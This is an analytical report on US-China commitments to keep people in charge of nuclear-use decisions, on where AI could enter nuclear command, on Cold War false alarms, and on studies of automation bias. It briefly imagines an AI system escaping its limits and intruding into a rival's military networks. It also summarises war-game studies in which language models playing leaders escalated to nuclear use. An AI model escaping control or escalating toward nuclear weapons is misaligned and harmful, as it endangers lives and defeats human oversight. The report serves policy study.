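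The Shenzhen agreement is also less well documented. Both governments published the Lima sentence, so each can quote the other's own words. An American official who wanted to hold China to the Shenzhen agreement could quote only Bessent's interview, and a Chinese official could answer that Xi had spoken only of keeping AI under human control. The Lima statement is therefore still the firmer of the two on nuclear use, though it is older and much narrower.

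### The incident channel

The results from Washington are better documented than Bessent's claim, because both governments published them. In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said that the new channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test new models before launch and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". That phrase is close to Xi's, but Bessent was describing a topic for discussion and did not tie it to nuclear weapons.

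If an AI system being tested in one country escaped its limits and broke into the other's military networks, the country under attack might conclude that its rival was preparing for war. A quick message saying that the intrusion was an accident and describing the efforts to stop it would give the attacked country's leaders another explanation to consider before they acted. The warning could matter a great deal if the networks were part of the nuclear command system, because an attack on them could look like the first step of a nuclear strike.

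Most of the practical details are still missing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. An AI incident may be hard to identify even for the company whose system caused it, and by the time engineers understand what happened, it may be too late for a warning to help. This makes the channel different from the Cold War "red telephone" to which some people have compared it, because leaders in that period mainly worried about missiles and armies, which both sides could recognise.

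Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to interpret. They would not restrain either country's AI development, and they include no enforcement or verification. Judging them this way seems right. The channel cannot show that a person controls the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it could make that person less likely to act on a misunderstanding.

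It's also hard to say how far the dialogue has got. The two governments promised to hold an exchange in November, which The Korea Times took to mean the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said in his speech that the work had begun. Neither government has made clear whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange or whether specialists were supposed to meet separately.

### The military channel and its record

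The two countries' militaries are working on a separate arrangement. After the Washington summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A working group first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the US side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei represented the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. They discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of anything agreed, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a Ukrainian site's summary of a South China Morning Post report.

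A memorandum of this kind would normally settle who may call whom, by what means and how soon the other side should reply. Neither government has said whether this one will mention AI. Bessent and He Lifeng, who are economic officials, have so far been responsible for the incident channel. The two arrangements could therefore both fail to cover a failure of AI inside a weapon or a warning system, because the people who understand AI incidents would be on a different line from the people who understand the weapons.

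A military hotline for AI incidents would close that gap. Duty officers on each side could report, for example, that a drone had crossed a border without orders, or that a faulty warning system had changed their forces' alert level. For the hotline to work quickly enough, the two sides would have to agree on a list of events to report and let officers admit a fault without first asking their political leaders. The country receiving the call would also have to decide whether to believe it, since it could not inspect the system that had failed.

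Experience with existing hotlines is discouraging. In August 2022 Beijing suspended its military hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have made little use of it since, according to UA.News. In October 2025 Hegseth and the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed to establish military channels, and a year later the working group was still discussing what those channels should be.

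The suspension in 2022 matters more than the slow progress. China closed the line when tension was high over Taiwan, the dispute most likely to bring the two militaries into conflict and so the one in which a hotline would be most needed. It similarly halted arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. As long as Beijing cuts off communication when Washington offends it, American planners can't count on anyone answering. Contact has improved somewhat. In August 2026 General Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, for the first in-person talks at that level in two years. Officers who have met may be more willing to pick up the phone, though Chinese officers would probably still need permission from their superiors.

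### What holds Washington back

Trump mainly objects to anything that might slow American AI. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop its progress. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. In Shenzhen he sounded more open to rules, telling Fox News he would accept reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

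None of this is an argument against the Lima statement. A rule that a person must decide on nuclear use does not slow the training of any model or lose an American company a sale. Bessent made much the same point about military operations in general when he said that requiring a human had "nothing to do with competition". Trump could repeat the Lima sentence without giving up any of the lead he wants to protect. We can only guess why he hasn't. He is probably less willing to repeat a sentence of Biden's, and an administration that leaves its China policy largely to the Treasury may not be thinking about nuclear command.

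His objection does apply to the steps that would make the statement firmer. An incident channel works only if each government will tell the other something about how its systems fail, and a serious exchange on testing would reveal something about what those systems can do. A president who is "not looking to open it up" will probably disclose as little as possible.

### What holds Beijing back

The Chinese government has less to lose from slower AI development but more to lose from openness about its nuclear forces. Its smaller arsenal gives it less reason than the United States or Russia to accept limits, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) points out. A smaller arsenal's survival also depends more on an enemy not knowing where the weapons are and how orders reach them. If the United States described how its command system keeps people in charge, it would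 give away relatively little, because it would still have thousands of warheads left. The same description from China could help an attacker work out how to prevent retaliation.

American trade policy makes this distrust worse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In the interview where he described the agreement on military AI, Bessent also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese officials now had more grounds for the complaint they had made in Geneva about technology controls.

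Despite its caution, Beijing has acknowledged the danger. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, three years before Lima, the Chinese government warned that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Lonergan, who quotes the paper, adds that Chinese leaders also see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern that American proposals do not address. Xi has now called for human control at two summits in a row, so he would probably accept a general sentence about it again. He would find it much harder to accept an American request for details of how China applies that principle to its own nuclear forces.

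## Which uses of AI in nuclear forces does the statement leave open?

The Lima statement leaves open nearly every use of AI in nuclear forces apart from letting a machine decide to fire. At least eight stages lie between the first sensor reading and the launch of a missile, and the statement covers only one, the leader's decision. Since 2022 the United States has used broader wording that also covers the work of informing a president's decision and carrying it out. China has not affirmed that wording.

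### The eight stages

The chain begins with detection. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines, and radars find the missile later in flight. Computers then fuse the readings into one picture of how many missiles are flying and where they are heading. In the third stage, attack assessment, officers judge whether that picture shows a real attack. Staff prepare options, and the leader decides. Officers then authenticate the order, so the forces know it came from the leader, and transmit it to the crews, who carry it out.

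The table shows what AI could do at each stage and whether each of the two wordings covers it. The last two columns are inferences, because neither wording lists the stages it applies to.

| Stage | What AI could do there | Lima statement | American wording of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out a launch from background heat and radar clutter; predict the path of a missile that manoeuvres | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the president |
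| Fusion of sensor data | Combine satellite and radar readings; resolve signals that conflict | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the president |
| Attack assessment | Estimate whether the attack is real, who launched it and what the targets are | Not covered | Covered |
| Preparation of options | Predict outcomes; rank or draft responses | Not covered | Covered |
| Leader's decision | Choose whether and how to respond | Covered | Covered |
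| Authentication | Check that an order is genuine; spot a forged one | Not covered, unless the machine could issue a valid order itself | Covered |
| Transmission | Find working links after an attack; detect intruders in the network | Not covered | Covered if critical to executing the decision |
| Execution by crews | Prepare, retarget and guide missiles; replace crew members | Probably not covered once a person has given the order | Covered |

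The last three stages are harder to judge. Once a leader has decided to launch, an automatic system could authenticate the order, transmit it and fire without breaching the Lima statement, because a person made the decision. A leader might also decide in advance, by switching on a system that fires if certain conditions are met. The former officials interviewed by ChinaTalk mentioned a precedent, the Soviet Perimeter or Dead Hand system, designed to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. In a fully automatic version, a person would choose the conditions and a machine would determine whether they had been met. The Lima statement does not settle whether that counts as human control.

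Much nuclear work also happens long before any launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, lists five functions of American nuclear command: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management includes maintenance and training, and planning includes writing war plans. If planners used AI to choose targets in peacetime, it would shape the options a president saw years later, but the Lima statement would not apply to it.

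### How the American wording differs

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised that a person would stay "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the four stages before the decision, and "executing" the three after it.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, compares this with the wording other nuclear states use. France has endorsed nearly the same formula. Britain promises to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times, however it uses AI. This establishes who is in charge but doesn't specify the stages at which people must take part. Lin also quotes an English version of China's account of the Lima meeting that adds "instead of AI" to the phrase about human control. The addition makes the link to AI explicit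 but still covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Lin thinks none of these statements goes far enough. He imagines a fully automated process that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. In his view, this would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, even though the leader would have only the machine's output on which to base a decision.

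His criticism applies fully to the Lima statement. It applies less well to the American formula, which a chain without people would violate by leaving no human in the loop for the actions that inform the president. The American text is weaker in its use of the word "critical", because the Pentagon could decide that a program that filters satellite data or ranks targets is not critical, and nobody outside would know. Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning information.

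### Which texts still apply

The 2022 review has no successor. On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan a new one because the 2018 review from Trump's first term was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* quotes him calling the first-term policy on what the United States declares about its weapons "very good". The promise about a human in the loop dates from 2022, so the 2018 review does not contain it.

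The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) describes a less formal "nuclear strategy review" that the Pentagon has since begun. Two officials said it was meant to give the White House more options, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Colby said there was also a "relook at the employment guidance", the instructions under which commanders plan for nuclear use. That guidance would be a natural place to keep the promise or quietly drop it.

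The October 2024 framework on AI in national security, which included the "informing and executing" formula, has almost certainly lapsed. The Biden administration published it alongside a memorandum called NSM-25, and it prohibited certain uses of AI outright, as EPIC, an American privacy group, notes. In June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as rescinding and replacing NSM-25, and ExecutiveGov adds that it rescinds "associated guidance".

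NSPM-11 is mainly about adopting AI quickly. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models and forbids suppliers to disable or modify a system without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The ban prevents a company from switching off a system in a crisis, but a company would also need permission to fix a fault. New Kerala's *Trump Signs Major AI Directive for US Military, Intelligence Security Framework* (2026) reports that Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new directive on autonomy in weapons, so the deadline was in early September.

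The end of the framework does not mean the administration has abandoned the principle. In May 2026, a month before the new memorandum, it told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* quotes this passage, which omits the 2022 reference to "critical" actions. The omission could make the promise stricter or looser, or it may just be an abridgement. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress endorsed a variant under which AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decisions. That principle covers the stages after the decision, not the warning and advice before it.

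The broader formula was therefore still American policy as late as May 2026. Even so, losing the framework may matter, because officials could use its list of prohibited uses to decide what software not to buy, whereas a report to a treaty conference is meant to let other governments know what to expect. Unless the Pentagon's own rules repeat the ban, officials can now overlook the principle more easily.

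Chinese policy has become less specific since the Lima statement. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government wrote that people should bear ultimate responsibility for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the white paper does not single out nuclear weapons and that China used similar language in 2021, before Lima. She sees this as a sign that the Chinese position is still unclear. The wording may not be a retreat, since "all relevant weapons systems" presumably includes nuclear weapons along with many others. But China has never said which systems it means, and a Chinese official could quote the white paper without committing China to anything on nuclear command.

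### What the two militaries are known to use

*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) points out that both governments still disclose little about AI's role in nuclear command. Public accounts rely on officials' statements, contracts, trade journals and a good deal of guesswork.

American commanders have been fairly open about how they intend to use AI. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said he needed data scientists and saw opportunities to move towards using machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture". He also repeated the 2022 formula in full. In a speech in October 2024, he had said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those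 decisions for us". Cotton thus wanted AI to help people make decisions but not to make them itself, which both the Lima statement and the 2022 formula allow as long as people stay involved.

Six months after the testimony, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with what Cotton told the Senate, unless Shanahan meant only systems that would act on their own. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American defence analysts, said in War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command was continuing. Their account seems more plausible than Shanahan's because it allows for Cotton's plans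 without assuming that anyone is in a hurry to carry them out.

Saalman has collected the most detailed evidence of Chinese work on AI for the stages before the decision to use nuclear weapons. She reports that CASIC, a state-owned missile manufacturer, began work by 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in flight, making them harder to track than ordinary warheads. Chinese engineers evidently want to use AI for detection and for combining sensor data, but this research does not establish that the warning network already uses it.

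Work relevant to preparing options is mostly at the stage of war games and trials. The Chinese company DataExa supplies China's military with an AI war-gaming simulator called AlphaWar. Chinese military researchers have also connected an experimental system to two commercial language models to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. The US Defense Department announced in December 2024 that it would try generative AI in 15 kinds of work, including command and control and decision support. Saalman does not tie any of these projects specifically to nuclear planning, though a military that trusted such tools in conventional war would find it easier to use them there too. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the leader's decision.

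There is even less evidence of AI being used in authentication and transmission. The US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists possible uses in very-low-frequency radio receivers, terminals that carry messages to aircrews, and conference calls that connect the president with other leaders, but the air force may not have installed any of them. In 2020 a Chinese military force reportedly ordered an AI platform for "early warning" of cyber threats, not missiles.

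A report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, concludes that Chinese nuclear orders would most likely pass from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run other campaigns. This short chain is fast, but it leaves fewer people who could question a mistaken order, so automating any part of it would matter more than in a system with many intermediate headquarters.

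Saalman relies most on inference when she writes about execution, and her survey is more useful for seeing where AI might be used than for confirming where it is. She thinks that AI could improve the guidance of China's DF-26 missile against moving ships, and that China's H-6N and H-20 bombers may have automated decision aids. She found no discussion of AI related to China's submarine-launched missiles. She also found no explicit mention of AI in the American Trident submarine missile, and describes the silo-based Minuteman III as not programmed to learn or adapt. Her evidence for the B-52 bomber is firmer and includes drones that inspect the aircraft for maintenance crews, though another item on her list, a hardened communications unit with a mobile phone network, is not obviously AI. She only supposes that the B-2 has similar features.

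The American government is most open about the uses furthest from a launch. In March 2024 the agency that maintains American warheads published a strategy for using AI in their design, manufacture and upkeep. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, and that some of the work would concern nuclear weapons security. Neither wording of the statement restricts these uses, and there is little reason to restrict them.

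### What Chinese experts think

Saalman's Chinese sources see benefits as well as dangers in using AI at the warning stage. In 2018 two scholars from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. This is close to the American view that keeping AI out of warning systems altogether would be a mistake.

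Other Chinese experts are more worried. Lu Chuanying, former head of a cyberspace governance centre, warned that people would doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies, described several ways AI in nuclear command would raise the risk of escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. None of these writers speaks for the armed forces, and Saalman notes that Chinese analyses draw heavily on Western writing. Still, Chinese negotiators could find domestic arguments both for limiting AI in the warning stages and for leaving it unrestricted there.

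### China's early-warning force

AI in the warning stages matters most under a policy of launch on warning, because any error in what the sensors appear to show then directly affects the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the Lima statement reserves for people.

The Pentagon's December 2025 annual assessment places China closer to that position. According to the passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, China "probably made progress" during 2024 on an early warning counterstrike and will probably keep training for it for the rest of the decade. The Washington Times (2025) reports from the same assessment that China's warning satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes.

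The Pentagon also cites China's launch of several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts took this as a sign that China could launch many silo-based missiles rapidly. They believe China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles "very likely intended to support" a counterstrike on warning of an attack (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025).

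An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to travel between the United States and China. If the alert takes four minutes, officers have roughly 25 left to assess the warning, brief the leadership, send an order and get the missiles out of their silos. A missile from a submarine near the Chinese coast would leave far less time. Automating the assessment would save some of those minutes, so the Jamestown Foundation argues that the move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI on warning data. This is an inference about motives, and Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that AI has not yet been directly linked to nuclear states' efforts to build launch-on-warning postures.

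The American assessment calls for caution, partly because its count of loaded silos is a judgement that satellite images have not yet confirmed. In July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues described China as still developing its three new silo fields. The nuclear section of the Pentagon report was also shorter than in earlier years, but Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon had changed the format to concentrate on new information. Omissions from the section are therefore not evidence that American analysts have changed their minds.

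Chinese sources partly confirm this. In the November 2025 white paper, the government lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is building, while repeating its policy of no first use. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the Rocket Force, wrote in 2020 that China could react within minutes and retaliate before the enemy's weapons landed. One retired officer's claim is weak evidence of what the force could do then, but it shows that a Chinese strategist saw nothing wrong with launching before impact.

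Beijing could regard a launch on warning as retaliation, and so as consistent with its no-first-use pledge. But if the warning were false, the launch would be the first use of nuclear weapons in the conflict. The pledge's credibility would then depend partly on the quality of the warning system, including any AI in it, and on whether people had enough time to question its warnings.

The United States faces the same problem. American officials usually call their option "launch under attack" and stress that several independent sensors would have to confirm the attack. Su and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, since American missiles would still launch before any incoming warhead had exploded. Independent sensors protect against the failure of one satellite or radar, but they would protect less well against an error in a single AI model that interpreted the data from all of them.

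In November 1979, someone set off a false alarm in the United States by loading a training tape into a working nuclear command computer, which then produced the signals of a real attack. Lin argues that an AI fusing all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic training tape is meant to match what the sensors would report. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. The American formula arguably requires such a person at the assessment stage, but the Lima statement does not.

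### Systems outside the chain

Some of the most important uses of AI are outside nuclear command, such as the search for an enemy's nuclear forces. Countries put missiles on submarines and lorries so that some will survive an attack and can strike back. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find these missiles, the country that owns them would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and would have more reason to fire early in a crisis.

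Analysts in both countries worry about this. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors might expose American missile submarines, and suggested missiles on lorries as a possible supplement. The Tsinghua scholars reported that China and Russia feared that America would track their mobile launchers. China is developing uncrewed underwater vehicles, and one model on sale there carries a sonar that could help detect submarines. Neither navy is known to be able to follow the other's submarines reliably. But governments plan their forces years ahead, so even the prospect of AI exposing their missiles could push them to build more warheads or prepare to launch faster.

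Missile defence could have a similar effect. Trump announced Golden Dome, a large American missile defence programme, in 2025, and an expert comment reposted as Wired-Gov's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that it could fuel a new arms race. AI could help such a defence tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors in the few minutes available. Chinese planners would see a better American defence as a threat to their smaller arsenal, because it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Neither the Lima statement nor the American formula covers missile defence, because an interceptor is not a nuclear weapon and firing it is not a decision to use nuclear weapons.

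Conventional attacks can also affect nuclear forces by accident. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner might believe a nuclear attack was coming. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, writes that Beijing is increasingly concerned about "cross-domain entanglement" between new technologies and older forms of warfare. Chinese and American experts share much the same worry here, but the Lima statement does not address it.

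AI's influence is hardest to trace when it comes through ordinary intelligence work. Shanahan mentions Project Maven, an American military programme that uses AI to analyse images, and language models that help staff define problems and analyse missions. Neither is a nuclear system, but an analyst's summary written with one of them could end up in a nuclear briefing. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other systems feed information into them. The "informing" half of the American formula might cover such a summary if it was critical to the president's decision, but only if someone knew that AI had helped to write it. Shanahan thinks leaders may not know. A president could make the decision personally, as the Lima statement requires, without realising how much of his information came from software.

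## Is a human at the final decision enough?

A human at the final decision is a safeguard only if that person can tell when the machines are wrong. A leader with a few minutes to decide usually can't, and has to rely on the people and software earlier in the chain. In three of the most serious false alarms of the Cold War, duty officers caught the mistake before any leader had to decide. More recent experiments show that people sometimes follow bad advice from a machine, though trained people do so less often.

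### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a training tape caused screens at several American command centres to show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a missile. It took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him on board.

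Lin claims in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI would have treated the tape as real. That is probably true of an AI that took its data from the affected computer. But the sensors were reporting nothing unusual, so an AI connected directly to them could have found the contradiction, perhaps faster than the officers did. The officers avoided the mistake because they could check the sensors without relying on that computer. A leader who saw only the computer's conclusion could not have made that check and would have had no obvious reason to ask for it.

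Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. The duty staff telephoned NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, where officers had no sign of an attack. Strategic Air Command still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The reported numbers kept changing in ways that made no military sense, and different command centres saw different totals, so officers concluded that the warning was false. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip that had put 2s instead of 0s in messages giving the number of missiles detected. The same chip caused another alert three days later.

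The Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, depended more on one person's judgement. A new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Soviet ground radars could not yet detect any missiles, because they would still have been below the horizon. His staff could see no missile exhaust in the satellite images. Petrov also distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later admitted he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

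In each case, people compared the warning with other information. The Americans had separate lines to the sensors or to another headquarters, and Petrov had the images and his own idea of how a war would begin. If a single AI assessment replaced the separate readings that officers now see, it could make such comparisons impossible. The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision, so it wouldn't prevent that.

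We can't tell from these cases how often people would catch a false alarm. We know about them partly because nobody fired. Petrov's reasoning could also have failed in a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command centres.

### How readily people follow a machine

Researchers have used simpler tasks to try to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested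 or still in training.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with some knowledge, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who have learned a little. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was often right, so these figures measure reliance on AI more than error. A well-tested human analyst changed more minds than a well-tested AI, and the AI changed more only when both were still in training.

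Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military staff because they saw no reason the two groups would perform this task differently. Their later work casts doubt on that. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, on the same task with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

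In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Being told that the adviser had been extensively tested made the cadets nearly twice as likely to change their answer, but made almost no difference to the public. Military training may explain the results, but the study was not designed to establish that.

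The study also reports the opposite error, rejecting good advice from a machine, in about 45% of trials for both groups. That figure is probably too high. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include nearly all of them, and many people recorded as rejecting good advice may already have been right. This is less of a problem for the comparison on wrong advice, because the cadets abandoned fewer correct answers even though they probably had more to abandon, having done better in practice.

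The cadets' results are encouraging but don't transfer easily to nuclear decisions. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft again. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one identifying feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the answer. A president receiving a summary of satellite data is in much the same position. The cadets also faced no risk of war, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

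Experience with a reliable machine may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People could therefore be especially likely to trust a warning system that had worked well for years when it made a serious mistake.

Military procedures can produce the same error even when operators are careful. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automatic settings. Training officers to question a machine won't help much if they are ordered to follow it.

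### Language models as nuclear leaders

If military staff use language models to summarise a crisis or draft options, the models' tendencies could affect what a leader sees. Researchers have looked for such tendencies by having models play national leaders. An early example is Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which used war games among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

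*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports nuclear use in almost all of 21 games in which AI models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each of the 329 turns, the two models playing assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

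At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes making a move more extreme changed it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

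Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it used in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because decisions under launch on warning always have a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A human player trying to win might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on all his findings. His study is better evidence that models can reason their way to nuclear use than it is of how often they would recommend it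 in a real crisis.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models single questions, with no score to win, about what a particular country should do. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each model answered every version of every question five times, giving 380,560 answers in total. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

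Both studies included GPT-5.2. Their results aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one when it answers a question. Even so, the gap between the results is a reason not to treat Payne's 95% as a general measure of how dangerous language models are.

For a military adviser, inconsistency may be the more practical problem. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and neither in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that a second answer might have recommended neither.

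The recommendations also depended on the country. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. This may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias, and some answers for China cited its no-first-use policy. Language may matter too. Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. American and Chinese officers could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same crisis.

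Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested what happens when a model advises a human leader. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and in Jensen and colleagues' study nobody had to act on the recommendations. A president might dismiss a nuclear threat that appeared in a list of options. But Jensen and colleagues fear that seeing such threats often could make them seem normal.

Both studies also lack a human comparison, so we don't know whether officials would have been more restrained in the same scenarios. An earlier US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it included no nuclear options. A more useful experiment would put officers in the same simulated nuclear crisis, with advice from a language model, human staff or nobody, and compare their decisions.

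### Setting a limit on accidents

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), published about three weeks after the Lima meeting, argued that governments should stop treating a human in the loop as proof of safety. False information can pass through several systems before anyone notices, and AI may work too fast for people to supervise it. The person making the final decision may trust the output too much, or distrust it so much that they hesitate over a real warning. Saltini and Pan would instead set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and judge every combination of people and machines against it.

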